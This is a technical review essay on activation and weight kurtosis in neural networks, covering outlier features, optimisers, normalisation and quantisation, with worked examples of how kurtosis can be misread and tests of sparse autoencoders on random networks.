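Within each model family, perplexity hardly varies, but first-token kurtosis varies by a factor of about 50 in GPT-2 and 100 in Llama 2. In the largest GPT-2 model, with 1.4 billion parameters, using both changes lowered first-token kurtosis from 1,656.5 to 3.1, with slightly better perplexity.

Kaul and colleagues call adaptive optimisers the primary cause of the outliers and treat the dominance of the first token as a separate problem. The Llama 2 results do not fit this well, because OrthoAdam had almost no effect there by itself but a very large one when combined with softmax-1. Normalisation also matters. In the shorter GPT-2 runs, OrthoAdam with softmax-1 gave a kurtosis of 3.0 when the normalisation layers used a single scale for all coordinates, but 380.9 when they used a separate scale for each. Adam gave 230.4 with separate scales. The optimiser,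 attention and normalisation can each keep kurtosis high when the others have been changed, so a high value is not enough to identify which of them is responsible.

### Normalisation and similar inputs

Elhage and colleagues had shown that simplifying normalisation does not remove outliers. Bobby He and colleagues found the same with a version that had no learned scales, and then removed normalisation altogether. Transformers without normalisation usually train poorly, so a fair comparison required providing its benefits in other ways. The group's Outlier Protected design reduces how much each layer adds to the residual stream and stops attention from collapsing onto single tokens.

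This design matched the standard one in performance. Both had a perplexity of 13.9 at 1.2 billion parameters, and the new design was slightly better at 100 million, with 18.9 against 19.1. At 7 billion parameters, the standard model's kurtosis exceeded 600 on average across layers while the new design's stayed below 10, with similar loss. That run used only 6 billion tokens, which is short for a model of that size, but kurtosis still differed at least tenfold throughout a longer run at 1.2 billion parameters, which used about 90 billion tokens.

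He and colleagues also measured kurtosis in checkpoints of the Pythia models and found that outlier features emerged during training there too. They relate this to the tendency of different inputs to produce increasingly similar activations in the deeper layers of many transformers. In the Pythia models, these activations are close to identical.

An exact identity connects this similarity to kurtosis. Take the activations of $d$ neurons on $n$ inputs, rescaled so that the average squared activation is 1. Let $G_{\alpha\beta}$ be the dot product of the activations for two inputs, and $F_{ij}$ the dot product of two neurons' activations across inputs. Then

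$$n^2d\,\mathrm{Kurt}+\sum_{i\neq j}F_{ij}^2=\sum_{\alpha,\beta}G_{\alpha\beta}^2$$

The right-hand side measures the similarity between inputs. If the inputs produce activations of equal size at right angles to one another, the right-hand side equals $nd^2$, so kurtosis cannot exceed $d/n$. With 768 neurons and 100 inputs, that limit is 7.7. If all the inputs produce the same activations, the limit rises to 768.

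Similar inputs therefore allow high kurtosis but do not guarantee it. If every neuron outputs 1 on every input, the inputs are identical but the kurtosis is only 1, and the other term on the left, the correlation between neurons, accounts for the whole sum. In He and colleagues' models, the connection between kurtosis and input similarity depended on the type of optimiser. In those trained with Adam, the layer with the highest kurtosis, above 1,000, also had the most similar inputs, with an average similarity above 0.8, and the two measures peaked at about the same time.

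This finding limits how far we can dismiss kurtosis as a product of the optimiser and architecture. CKA compares the same table of dot products between inputs, after centring it, so a change in the table is a change in representation. Changes in kurtosis while training a model with Adam may therefore reflect a real reorganisation, although the same reorganisation under another optimiser might leave kurtosis low. He et al. suggest that outliers arise partly from the task. The clearest evidence is that their design and the standard one had similar kurtosis in the final layers.

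### Removing outliers at larger scale

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, combined several of these ideas in a model with 1.4 billion parameters. They replaced Adam with Muon for most of the network. Muon takes a step close to $UV^{\top}$, where $U\Sigma V^{\top}$ is the singular value decomposition of a weight matrix's gradient. This keeps the gradient's main directions but gives them equal strength, without scaling each weight's update separately.

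Park and colleagues also used a single scale in each normalisation layer. They still trained the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output, with Adam to save computation. They added a learned matrix next to each embedding layer to stop outliers from spreading out of the embeddings.

After 100 billion tokens, the standard Adam model had an excess kurtosis of 1,818.56 and the fully modified model had 0.04. Their average scores on ten benchmarks were 41.5 and 41.4, and the modified model had lower perplexity, 11.2 against 11.4. This is the largest reported reduction in kurtosis at nearly equal performance. The modified model's kurtosis also stayed low throughout a further run of 1 trillion tokens.

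Changing the optimiser did little by itself. With Muon for most of the network and no other modification, excess kurtosis was still 1,575.12. Adding one of the other two changes reduced it to 66.69, and adding the other instead reduced it to 703.23. Another model, in which Muon also trained the embeddings, ended at 361.35, so large outliers can form without Adam. These results support the claim that training choices determine kurtosis, but they are evidence against Adam being the only cause.

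*Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) also compares Adam with Muon, with more mixed results. Weight distributions did not explain why the Adam and Muon models responded differently to quantisation. Activation kurtosis was lower with Muon on four benchmarks. It was slightly higher on another, a set of science questions, although the Muon model was still more robust to quantisation there. Activation kurtosis depends on the text as well as the model, so a comparison on one set of inputs may not hold for another.

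A checkpoint's kurtosis can also reflect an optimiser used earlier in training. *S2D* (Chavan, Lele and colleagues, 2026) studied image models that had already been trained for a long time with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. Switching to Muon for the final stage of training left large outliers in place.

Chavan and colleagues measured outliers by the largest activation, which increased from CLIP to SigLIP to SigLIP2, three models with the same architecture and successively more training. They attribute the increase to longer optimisation with AdamW rather than to greater capability. The comparison can't separate these explanations, because the later models also learned from more data and came from different training programmes.

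In a more informative second experiment, they traced the largest activations in SigLIP2 to a few singular directions of the preceding weight matrix. Three directions supplied 95 per cent of the largest activation in layer 5 and 99 per cent in layer 9, but only 6 per cent in layer 1. S2D penalises the largest singular values during the final stage of training. This cut the largest activation from 176 to 60 in layer 5 and from 1,166 to 615 in layer 9, while accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 85.0 per cent. The model therefore did not need activations that large to classify images, even though it had formed them over a long training run. The remaining activations were still large, so the experiment does not show that the model could do without outliers altogether.

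### Different architectures, different sources

Softmax attention cannot be the only architectural source of outliers, because they also occur in models without it. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (Dong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen models, which use softmax attention, with GLA, which instead uses learned gates to control how much earlier information the model keeps.

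As attention in Qwen became more concentrated during training, the maximum score entering softmax rose from 4 to 10, and the kurtosis of the scores also rose. Softmax never gives exactly zero weight, so the only way to ignore a token almost completely is to make its score much lower than the others. GLA has a similar problem, because a gate needs a very negative input, around −120, to erase earlier information and a large positive one to keep it.

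The multilayer perceptrons in both models are a further source. Each multiplies two projections of its input, one of which acts as a gate. Dong and colleagues found that the two sets of weights became steadily more alike, which they attribute to long training with weight decay. When the projections match, the output grows with the square of the input. In a simplified case where the projections are Gaussian and the gate applies no nonlinearity, the product has a kurtosis of 9 if the projections are independent and 15 if they are identical. Weight decay can thus raise activation kurtosis even though it shrinks the weights.

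Activation kurtosis was volatile early in training in both models. Large values appeared briefly in one coordinate, then in another, before settling in a small, fixed set. An early spike in a kurtosis curve may therefore reflect a temporary outlier, and a later plateau a permanent one. The choice of layer can also change the shape of the curve. Dong and colleagues found that outliers tended to accumulate in the last few layers, but He and colleagues rarely found the most extreme ones there.

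The excess kurtosis of the weights changed more smoothly, rising steadily to more than 2 in Qwen3 and levelling off near 1.1 in GLA. This difference is consistent with an effect of attention design but does not isolate it. The models have 1.7 and 1.3 billion parameters respectively, and are not versions of one model matched for loss.

Weight and activation kurtosis need not have the same cause. *When Flat Minima Fail* (2026) reports that a model's excess weight kurtosis rose from 1.2 to a peak of 27.9 at step 87,000, then fell sharply while its performance under 4-bit quantisation collapsed. The paper presents this as refuting the idea that accumulating outliers caused the collapse. The fall counts against a build-up of extreme weights, but Park and colleagues' explanation concerns activations, which the test did not measure. The correlation between kurtosis and quantisation damage in the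 final phase is also weak (−0.26) and comes from fewer than 16 checkpoints.

### Whether the outliers do useful work

The best objection to this view is that a network may use its outliers, whatever first produced them. A massive activation is nearly the same for every input, so later layers can use it as a constant. For this reason, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, by Yann LeCun and collaborators at New York University, describes massive activations as implicit parameters of the model. They act much like a bias, a fixed number that a layer adds to its result.

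Such a constant can control how much the rest of the network contributes. Attention sinks are tokens that attract attention regardless of their meaning, and massive activations often occur at them. According to *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026), sinks carry little information into a head's output, but the attention they absorb scales down the contribution of every other token. If a sink takes 90 per cent of the attention and adds almost nothing, the output shrinks to about a tenth of what it would otherwise be. The paper makes a similar argument for the residual stream, where normalisation divides all coordinates by their overall size, so one very large coordinate makes the others smaller. It reports that removing normalisation reduced the outliers but harmed performance and stability.

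Earlier work on quantisation supports the same conclusion. Dong and colleagues cite a finding that forcing outliers into low precision makes a trained model's performance collapse. High kurtosis may therefore be a sign that the network has learned to switch off parts of its own computation.

But even if removing outliers damages a trained model, a model trained differently may not need them. In experiments by He and colleagues, removing normalisation did not reduce performance once its other functions had been replaced. Softmax-1 lets an attention head give almost no weight to any token, and it did not worsen perplexity in Kaul and colleagues' models. Park and colleagues' modified model still had attention sinks, but no massive activations. Most tokens received strongly negative attention scores in their Adam model, while the scores in the modified model were more balanced. Softmax depends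 only on the differences between scores, so both models could ignore irrelevant tokens. The function that outliers serve seems to be useful, but extreme values are only one way to provide it.

Models with equal loss may also have learned different things. Loss is an average over many tokens, so better predictions on one kind of text could cancel out worse predictions on another. Park and colleagues' benchmark scores make a large difference in general ability unlikely, but the scores do not show whether the two models have the same internal features. The case against kurtosis as a general measure of progress is therefore stronger than the case that outliers have no effect on what a network represents.

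*TWEO* (2026) concludes that extreme outliers are data-independent products of training, based on experiments on a Qwen model that separate the effects of trained weights, embeddings and input text. Testing a trained model on different inputs can show that its outliers do not depend on the current text, but its weights still came from training on real data. To test whether outliers require meaningful data, one could train matched models with Adam on ordinary text and on text with shuffled tokens, and compare their kurtosis curves.

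## Why the same change in kurtosis can have different causes

Researchers have drawn different conclusions from kurtosis curves partly because kurtosis discards most of the information in the data. In a layer of width 1,000, each token has 1,000 activations, and fixing their mean, variance and kurtosis still leaves 997 degrees of freedom. Many different changes in a network therefore produce the same change in kurtosis, so nobody can infer the cause from the change in kurtosis alone.

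A change in kurtosis can still be evidence for a cause if the change is more common when that cause is present. Suppose kurtosis rises in nine out of ten training runs that form interpretable features, and in six out of ten matched runs that do not. Seeing a rise then multiplies the odds that features have formed by only 1.5. The evidence is weaker when other causes can easily produce the same rise, and some can.

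### One extreme value

Kaul and colleagues analyse a simple model of a token's activations. All $D$ coordinates are independent Gaussians with variance 1, and one of them has a constant $\alpha$ added to it. The average fourth power of that coordinate is $\alpha^4+6\alpha^2+3$, compared with 3 for each of the others. Ignoring the small effect of subtracting the mean, the kurtosis is

$$\mathrm{Kurt}\approx\frac{3+6\alpha^2/D+\alpha^4/D}{(1+\alpha^2/D)^2}$$

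The table gives the values for 1,000 coordinates, with the mean subtracted.

| Size of the one outlier | Kurtosis |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 10 | 11.2 |
| 30 | 226 |
| 100 | 825 |
| 300 | 976 |
| 1,000 | 996 |

Raising one of 1,000 activations from 10 to 100 multiplies the kurtosis by 74, even if the others stay the same. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 increases the kurtosis by only a fifth, because the kurtosis of 1,000 numbers cannot exceed about 998. A plateau in a kurtosis curve may therefore mean that an outlier has stopped growing, or that it is still growing but the kurtosis is already near its maximum.

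Kurtosis can also fall because a new outlier has appeared. If a second coordinate grows to 100 as well, the kurtosis drops from 825 to about 452, because the sum of fourth powers doubles while the squared variance almost quadruples.

The ceiling also affects comparisons between real models. Among the GPT-2 models that Kaul and colleagues trained in the standard way, the maximum activation at the first token was 31 times as high in the largest model as in the smallest (56,798 versus 1,856), but kurtosis at that token was only about five times as high (1,657 versus 314). The largest model was also four times as wide (2,048 versus 512), and that difference alone would produce most of the difference in kurtosis.

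### The same neurons or different ones

High per-token kurtosis shows that a few neurons dominate at each token, but not whether they are the same neurons every time. Neuroscientists face this problem when they use kurtosis to measure sparse coding, in which each image strongly activates only a few neurons. *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates* (Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno, 2021) simulated two populations of 100 neurons. In one, each image activated a different random set of neurons. In the other, the same neurons responded most strongly to every image. Both populations had an excess kurtosis of 1.705.

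The two populations differ in how strongly each one's responses to different images are correlated. The correlation was 0 when the active neurons changed between images and 1 when they stayed the same. The second population responds identically to every image, so its activity carries no information about which image is present. In 15 sets of recordings from macaque monkeys, Lehky and colleagues found average correlations between 0.59 and 0.98. They concluded that some earlier reports of sparse coding may have reflected neurons that are always more active than their neighbours.

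Artificial networks contain the same kind of neuron. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found layers in which a few coordinates are large and nearly constant at every token, especially in models of proteins and images. They measure this with

$$\gamma=\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert\sigma\rVert}$$

where $\mu$ lists each coordinate's mean over tokens, $\sigma$ lists each coordinate's standard deviation, and the bars denote the length of the list as a vector. In their examples, $\gamma$ is below 1 in GPT-2 and about 15 in the protein model AlphaFold3.

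Simon and colleagues contrast these constant coordinates with spikes at individual tokens, which they say researchers often measure with kurtosis. But either can raise the neuron-scale kurtosis that He and colleagues use. Suppose 999 neurons in a layer of 1,000 have a root-mean-square size of 1. The remaining neuron has a root-mean-square size of 100 if it always outputs 100, or if it outputs 1,000 on one input in a hundred and zero otherwise. Neuron-scale kurtosis is about 827 in both cases, although the constant neuron works like a fixed bias and the other detects a rare kind of input. If the other 999 neurons are Gaussian with mean zero, $\gamma$ is about 3.2 with the constant neuron and 0.1 with the detector, and average per-token kurtosis is about 825 and 13, respectively.

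### Changes in the test inputs

Activation kurtosis can change when the network has not. Consider a neuron whose activations are Gaussian with variance 1 on French text and zero on everything else. If a fraction $p$ of the test inputs are French, the average fourth power is $3p$ and the variance is $p$, so

$$\mathrm{Kurt}=\frac{3p}{p^2}=\frac{3}{p}$$

The kurtosis is 30 if a tenth of the inputs are French and 300 if a hundredth are. A researcher who tested one checkpoint on the first mix of inputs and a later checkpoint on the second would see a tenfold rise, even if the two checkpoints were identical. The risk is greater when researchers compute kurtosis on the current training batch, because the mix of training data may change during the run.

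In Lehky and colleagues' recordings from a monkey, kurtosis depended on the images shown and even more on the number of neurons. The same 66 neurons had an average excess kurtosis of 2.24 for striped patterns and 3.04 for natural images. Populations of ten neurons, put together from separate recording sessions, had an average excess kurtosis of −0.72 and −0.59 for the same two sets of images. Random groups of ten drawn from the 66 gave results close to these lower values, so the difference came from the size of the population. Ten independent Gaussian values have an average excess kurtosis of about −0.55, so a sample of ten could hardly have revealed sparse coding.

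### Unequal scales

Pooling Gaussian rows of different scales raises kurtosis, as in the earlier example of a weight matrix that reached 4.9. In general, if the rows have mean zero and variances $v$, the pooled kurtosis is

$$3\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[v^2]}{(\mathbb{E}[v])^2}=3\left(1+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(v)}{(\mathbb{E}[v])^2}\right)$$

In that example, half the rows have variance 1 and half have variance 9. These variances have a mean of 5 and a variance of 16, so the pooled kurtosis is $3(1+16/25)=4.92$.

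In a network with rectifiers, this rise can occur without any change in what the network computes. In a hidden layer with Gaussian incoming and outgoing weights, we can triple the incoming weights and bias of half the neurons and divide their outgoing weights by three. Tripling a rectifier's input triples its output, so the smaller outgoing weights cancel the change and the next layer receives exactly what it did before. The kurtosis of the incoming matrix still rises from 3 to 4.92, and so does that of the outgoing matrix, where half the weights now have a ninth of their original variance.

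The increase can be much larger if fewer neurons change. If one neuron in a hundred has its incoming weights multiplied by ten and its outgoing weights divided by ten, the kurtosis of the incoming matrix rises from 3 to about 77. The outgoing matrix stays close to 3, because a few unusually small weights barely affect kurtosis. The gated perceptrons in many language models allow the same rescaling, since one of their two projections reaches the output without passing through a nonlinearity.

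The rescaled network is equivalent to the original at the checkpoint, but it would not train in the same way. The gradients of the tripled weights are a third of their former size, and those of the reduced weights are three times larger, so the two networks may diverge with further training.

Unequal activity across neurons has a similar effect on activation kurtosis. In *Comparison of IT Neural Response Statistics with Simulations*, Dong, Liu and Hu (2017) warn that apparent sparseness can be an artefact of some neurons being more active overall than others. They describe correcting for this by dividing each neuron's responses by its mean response before comparing neurons. If a network's activations can be negative, their mean may be close to zero, so the root mean square is a safer divisor.

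Recordings from 674 neurons in monkeys shown 806 images illustrate this. Excess kurtosis averaged 12.51 when calculated across neurons for each image, but 3.50 when calculated across images for each neuron, although both figures describe the same table of responses. Dividing each neuron's responses by their mean can't change the kurtosis for that neuron. It raised the average for an image to 17.35 but lowered the median from 9.61 to 7.98. Differences in overall activity between neurons were evidently not the only source of the high kurtosis, and for some images they must have lowered it.

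Dividing by the mean removes the consistent differences between neurons that appear when the same ones always dominate. Lehky and colleagues warn that this brings the correlation between responses misleadingly close to zero. A researcher who also needs the correlation should compute it from the original activations.

### Rotations and rectifiers

Kurtosis can also change because features have moved onto or away from individual neurons. Suppose a neuron's activation is a weighted sum of independent parts,

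$$Y=\sum_i a_iX_i,\qquad \sum_i a_i^2=1$$

where each $X_i$ has mean 0 and variance 1. Expanding the fourth power and dropping the terms that average to zero gives

$$\mathbb{E}[Y^4]=\sum_i a_i^4\,\mathbb{E}[X_i^4]+3\sum_{i\neq j}a_i^2a_j^2$$

Squaring the condition on the coefficients gives $1=\sum_i a_i^4+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i^2a_j^2$. Subtracting three times this from the line above leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[Y^4]-3=\sum_i a_i^4\left(\mathbb{E}[X_i^4]-3\right)$$

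The neuron's excess kurtosis is therefore the sum of the excess kurtoses of its parts, each multiplied by the fourth power of its coefficient. For example, if two neurons each carry one feature with an excess kurtosis of 20, rotating their shared plane by 20 degrees reduces the excess of both neurons to about 16, and rotating it by 45 degrees reduces it to 10. The features are still present after either rotation, and a later layer could recover them by reversing it.

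A rise in kurtosis from 3 to 20 may mean that a network has formed new features, or that existing features once spread across several neurons now line up with single neurons. In a related case, the weights of a neuron in a modular-addition network change from random values to a cosine, which lowers kurtosis in one basis and raises it in another.

Rotation has an even greater effect on a single large outlier. In Kaul and colleagues' model, a suitable rotation spreads an outlier of 100 evenly over all 1,000 coordinates, adding $100/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 3.2, to each. Adding the same constant to every value does not change kurtosis, so the outlier no longer raises it. Kurtosis falls from 825 to 3, while the vector's length stays the same.

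Applying a rectifier to a standard Gaussian gives an output with a kurtosis of about 5.4. The first four powers of the output have averages of $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, $1/2$, $2/\sqrt{2\pi}$ and $3/2$. These give a variance of 0.341 and an average fourth power of the deviations from the mean of 0.628, so the kurtosis is $0.628/0.341^2$, or about 5.4.

This figure depends on the neuron's bias, which moves the Gaussian to the left or right before the rectifier cuts it off.

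| Mean of the rectifier's input | Share of inputs on which the neuron is active | Kurtosis of the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 2.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 5.4 |
| −1 | 16% | 22.9 |

Changing one bias can therefore raise a neuron's kurtosis from below the Gaussian value to more than seven times it. The neuron becomes more selective but still responds to the same direction in its input.

### The same kurtosis after shuffling

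The reverse problem also occurs, since shuffling the entries of a weight matrix changes what it computes but, as noted earlier, not its kurtosis. For example, the matrices

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

contain the same four numbers and both have a kurtosis of 1. The left-hand matrix passes on both of its inputs unchanged. The right-hand one outputs their sum and a zero, so the inputs can't be recovered.

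In *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) fully trained ResNet-20, an image-recognition network, then removed its smallest weights and reset the rest to their values at step 500 or step 2,000 of training. With only 16.8 per cent of its weights left, the network could be retrained to its original accuracy. But when they shuffled the remaining weights within each layer before retraining, the network did no better than one that started from its original random weights. The shuffling left every layer's kurtosis unchanged but removed the benefit of the first 500 or 2,000 steps.

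This is close to the shuffling experiment that a reader of Conjecture's post later proposed. In ResNet-20, the distribution of the weights gave no advantage by itself. The result may not hold for Pythia, because Pythia is a language model and Frankle and colleagues used weights from early in training.

When Frankle and colleagues exchanged weights only with others of the same sign, the networks from step 2,000 did substantially better, although this kind of shuffling also leaves kurtosis unchanged. They also found that accuracy tended to be lower after larger disturbances to the weights, with correlations of about −0.7 between accuracy and the standard deviation of the disturbance. Shuffling may therefore be harmful mainly because it moves the weights far from their trained values.

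The arrangement of weights can matter even when training has not changed them. *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs* (2020) treats the weights of a trained recurrent network, which feeds its activity back into itself, as the sum of its initial random weights and a learned change. Shuffling only the random part keeps its statistics but, according to the paper's calculation for a linear network, weakens the output, because the learned change had adapted to those particular random weights.

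### Measurements that separate the causes

Each of the causes above has a measurement that would reveal it.

| Possible cause | Measurement | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinate grew | Leave out the largest coordinate | Kurtosis returns to about 3 |
| The relevant inputs became rarer | Use the same inputs at every checkpoint | The change disappears |
| Rows of weights have different scales | Compute kurtosis for each row | About 3 in every row |
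| Features moved onto single neurons | Compute CKA between checkpoints | CKA stays near 1 |
| A bias shifted | Measure before the rectifier | Kurtosis is the same at both checkpoints |

A histogram is the simplest addition to a kurtosis curve. It shows whether high kurtosis comes from one isolated point, a second cluster or a smooth heavy tail. The vertical axis should be logarithmic, because one value in 1,000 is invisible on a linear scale.

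Kurtosis also needs to be reported separately for each layer and neuron, because averages hide where a change happened. If the mean kurtosis over 24 layers rises by 12.5, every layer may have risen by 12.5, or one layer may have risen by 300 while the others stayed the same. *Deep Gated Hebbian Predictive Coding*, which describes a network model of the visual cortex, measures selectivity by the kurtosis of each neuron and sparseness by the kurtosis across neurons. Reporting both shows whether activity has become concentrated in time, across neurons or both.

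Recomputing kurtosis without the largest values helps distinguish a few dominant values from a generally heavy tail. Removing the single outlier with a value of 100 lowers the kurtosis from 825 to 3, but removing the largest of 1,000 weights in the pooled example would barely change its kurtosis of 4.92. Removing the largest value lowers kurtosis slightly even in Gaussian data, so the same procedure should be run on random Gaussian numbers for comparison.

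Comparing the network's own coordinates with a random rotation is more useful for per-neuron kurtosis than for per-token kurtosis. A random rotation points any vector in a random direction, so a token's activations will have a kurtosis near 3 after rotation, whatever their kurtosis was before. Elhage and colleagues found a value of almost exactly 3 after rotation, which is expected with or without a privileged basis, so their evidence for a privileged basis was the high value before rotation.

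Per-neuron kurtosis does not always fall to 3 after a rotation. Suppose all of a layer's activations are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 on half the inputs and 3 on the other half. Every neuron and every random direction then has a kurtosis of 4.92. If kurtosis stays high after rotation, the heavy tails come from differences between inputs that affect the whole layer, or from a few directions that dominate the variance, rather than from individual neurons having a special role. Simon and colleagues report that activations in some real models have heavier tails than a Gaussian along random directions.

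Researchers can also check whether a less sensitive statistic shows the same change. L-kurtosis uses differences between sorted values instead of fourth powers. Draw four values at random and sort them from $x_{(1)}$ to $x_{(4)}$, and draw a separate pair $x$ and $y$. Then

$$\text{L-kurtosis}=\frac{\frac{1}{4}\,\mathbb{E}\left[x_{(4)}-3x_{(3)}+3x_{(2)}-x_{(1)}\right]}{\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,|x-y|}$$

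L-kurtosis is 0 for a uniform distribution, 0.123 for a Gaussian and 0.236 for a Laplace, and it is always below 1. For the 1,000 coordinates with one outlier, it is about 0.135 when the outlier is 10 and 0.25 when it is 100. Ordinary kurtosis rises from 11 to 825 between those two cases. If kurtosis jumps while L-kurtosis barely changes, a few values are probably responsible. L-kurtosis does still respond to outliers, reaching about 0.68 when the outlier is 1,000, so it is more informative than kurtosis for very large outliers, where kurtosis has almost stopped responding.

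A change in kurtosis can also be a sign that training is about to fail. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) compares a failed and a successful run of a language model trained with 8-bit numbers. In the failed run, kurtosis behaved abnormally long before the loss diverged. During that period, the changing kurtosis and ordinary loss could have been mistaken for a hidden reorganisation. A second run with the same data at higher precision would help to distinguish impending failure from reorganisation, since a change caused by rounding errors should not appear there.

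## When an added compressor or probe is what has learned

Changes in kurtosis can come from the network, its test inputs, or an auxiliary module, which is a trained component that researchers attach to the network. Examples include sparse autoencoders; probes, which are small classifiers that predict one property, such as a text's topic, from the activations; and compressors, which map activations or text to a shorter representation. If researchers compute kurtosis on a module's output, it may rise because the module learned, even though the network did not change.

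### A compressor on a frozen network

Suppose 16 independent sources drive a layer of 16 neurons. Each source has mean 0, variance 1 and an excess kurtosis of 27. For example, a source could be zero on 29 inputs out of 30 and otherwise take a fixed positive or negative value with equal probability. Each neuron mixes all 16 sources in equal amounts, with signs that follow one of the 16 Hadamard patterns. The network's weights are frozen.

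A compressor unit reads this layer through its own weights. Before training, it also mixes the sources evenly, with a coefficient of 1/4 on each so that the squares sum to 1. By the formula for mixtures given earlier, its excess kurtosis is

$$16\times\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^4\times 27=\tfrac{27}{16}\approx 1.7$$

Training then adjusts the unit's weights until 15 of the sources cancel and only one remains. The unit's excess kurtosis is now 27, although the network has not changed.

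The rise can also look like a sudden event. If a share $q$ of the unit's squared coefficients is on one source and the rest is spread evenly over the others, the excess kurtosis is

$$27\left(q^2+\frac{(1-q)^2}{15}\right)$$

| Share on one source | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| 6% (even mixture) | 1.7 |
| 25% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 7.2 |
| 80% | 17.4 |
| 100% | 27 |

If the share grows at a steady rate, kurtosis barely changes at first and then climbs quickly. Someone who saw only this curve might mistake the bend for a reorganisation of the network.

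The even mixture has the lowest possible starting kurtosis. A unit with random weights starts higher, with an average excess kurtosis of 4.5, because some sources happen to get larger weights than others.

The same rise from 1.7 to 27 could also come from a change in the network alone. For example, a frozen compressor that reads a single neuron would give the same two readings if the network trained until that neuron carried only one source.

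There is no known published case of kurtosis being misread in exactly this way. The nearest evidence comes from other measurements made through trained modules, mostly SAEs.

### SAEs on networks that have learned nothing

Training an added module on a network with random weights can show how much the module itself contributes. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version of each model, they replaced every weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. In another, they used the model as it was before its first training step.

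They scored 100 features from each SAE for automated interpretability. In this test, a language model sees passages that activate a feature and writes an explanation of the feature. A language model then uses the explanation to distinguish passages with the right tokens marked from passages with the wrong tokens marked.

The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in small models. A control in which each token received new random numbers every time it appeared scored close to chance. The SAEs could therefore score well without a trained network, but only if their inputs were consistent. Heap and colleagues suggest that text may already have a sparse structure, which random networks preserve or even amplify, but they leave the explanation open.

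SAE features in random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, whereas those in trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. A unit that responds equally to every occurrence of one token, and to nothing else, has a kurtosis of about 10,000 if that token makes up one in every 10,000 tokens of the text. An SAE on a random network might therefore have a higher kurtosis than one on a trained network, so kurtosis could easily mislead about which network has been trained.

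An SAE's design also directly affects the kurtosis of its output. The SAEs in this study kept the 32 most active units at each token and set the others to zero. If $k$ of $n$ units are active and equally strong, the kurtosis across the units is about $n/k-2$. Heap and colleagues tried SAEs between 16 and 128 times as wide as the layers of Pythia-160M, which have 768 neurons each. By this formula, with 32 active units, the kurtosis would rise from about 382 to 3,070 over that range, whatever the model or the SAE had learned.

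Some other tests do separate trained from random networks. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs trained on Pythia-1B before and after the model's own training. Automated interpretability scores were only slightly higher for the trained model. The difference was much larger in sparse probing, which trains a classifier on the few SAE units most related to a known concept. It was also large in a test that removes a few units to stop a classifier from relying on a misleading association, such as one between gender and profession.

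However, one test favoured the random network. It measures whether removing the units for one concept harms only the classifier for that concept. Karvonen and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from this result, because they designed these tests to compare SAEs on the same model, and the classifiers were less accurate on the random network even before any units were removed.

In their results, probes trained directly on the activations were 94 per cent accurate on the trained network and 84 per cent on the random one, which serves as a baseline. The random network had learned nothing, so the 84 per cent must come from information already in the text and from training the probes. Only the remaining ten percentage points are evidence of what the network learned.

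### SAEs with random parts

A complementary test keeps the trained network and limits what the module can learn. Besides its decoder, an SAE has an encoder, which determines which units are active. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze the decoder at random values in one version and the encoder in another, and trained the rest of the SAE. In a third version, they let the decoder directions move but kept each at a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The scores below are on a scale where 1 is best.

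| Test | Fully trained SAEs | SAEs with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing the model's answers | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A high score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the network's own features. But the comparison doesn't show that the SAEs had learned nothing. When one part was frozen, the other could still adapt to it. The cosine limit was also fairly loose, since training can account for 36 per cent of the squared length of a direction that has a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point.

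Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also used artificial data with 3,200 known features. Each was active on one input in 160, so about 20 were active at a time. They gave four types of SAE the correct number of units and the correct average number of active units. Three types explained about 67 per cent of the variance but found almost none of the features. One of these types matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine above 0.8. The fourth type found 99.9 per cent of the features.

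Kurtosis would probably not have revealed the failure. If SAE units and true features are each simply on or off, and on for one input in 160, both have a kurtosis of about 158. Because the researchers had chosen the right number of active units, the SAEs' kurtosis would match that of the true features even when almost all the directions were wrong.

### The same model with a different dictionary

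The choice of training data for a module can also create or remove an apparent event in the network's history. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied how the unembedding matrix develops by training a relative of the SAE jointly on the matrix at 32 checkpoints of Pythia-1B. This produced a dictionary of features, each with its own vector at every checkpoint. Changes in the vector's length show when the feature grows or fades.

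In the main dictionary, 24.1 per cent of the features were strong early in training and then faded. When He, Shen and colleagues fitted a second dictionary to the same language model, using only checkpoints from step 256 onwards, that share dropped to 0.02 per cent.

The missing checkpoints alone do not explain this. When the researchers kept the main dictionary but ignored everything before step 256, they still classified 25.4 per cent of its features as early-fading. The fading therefore depended on fitting the dictionary to checkpoints close to the random start. In Pythia-160M, a stronger sparsity penalty on the dictionary also cut the share of early-fading features from 43.2 to 6.8 per cent.

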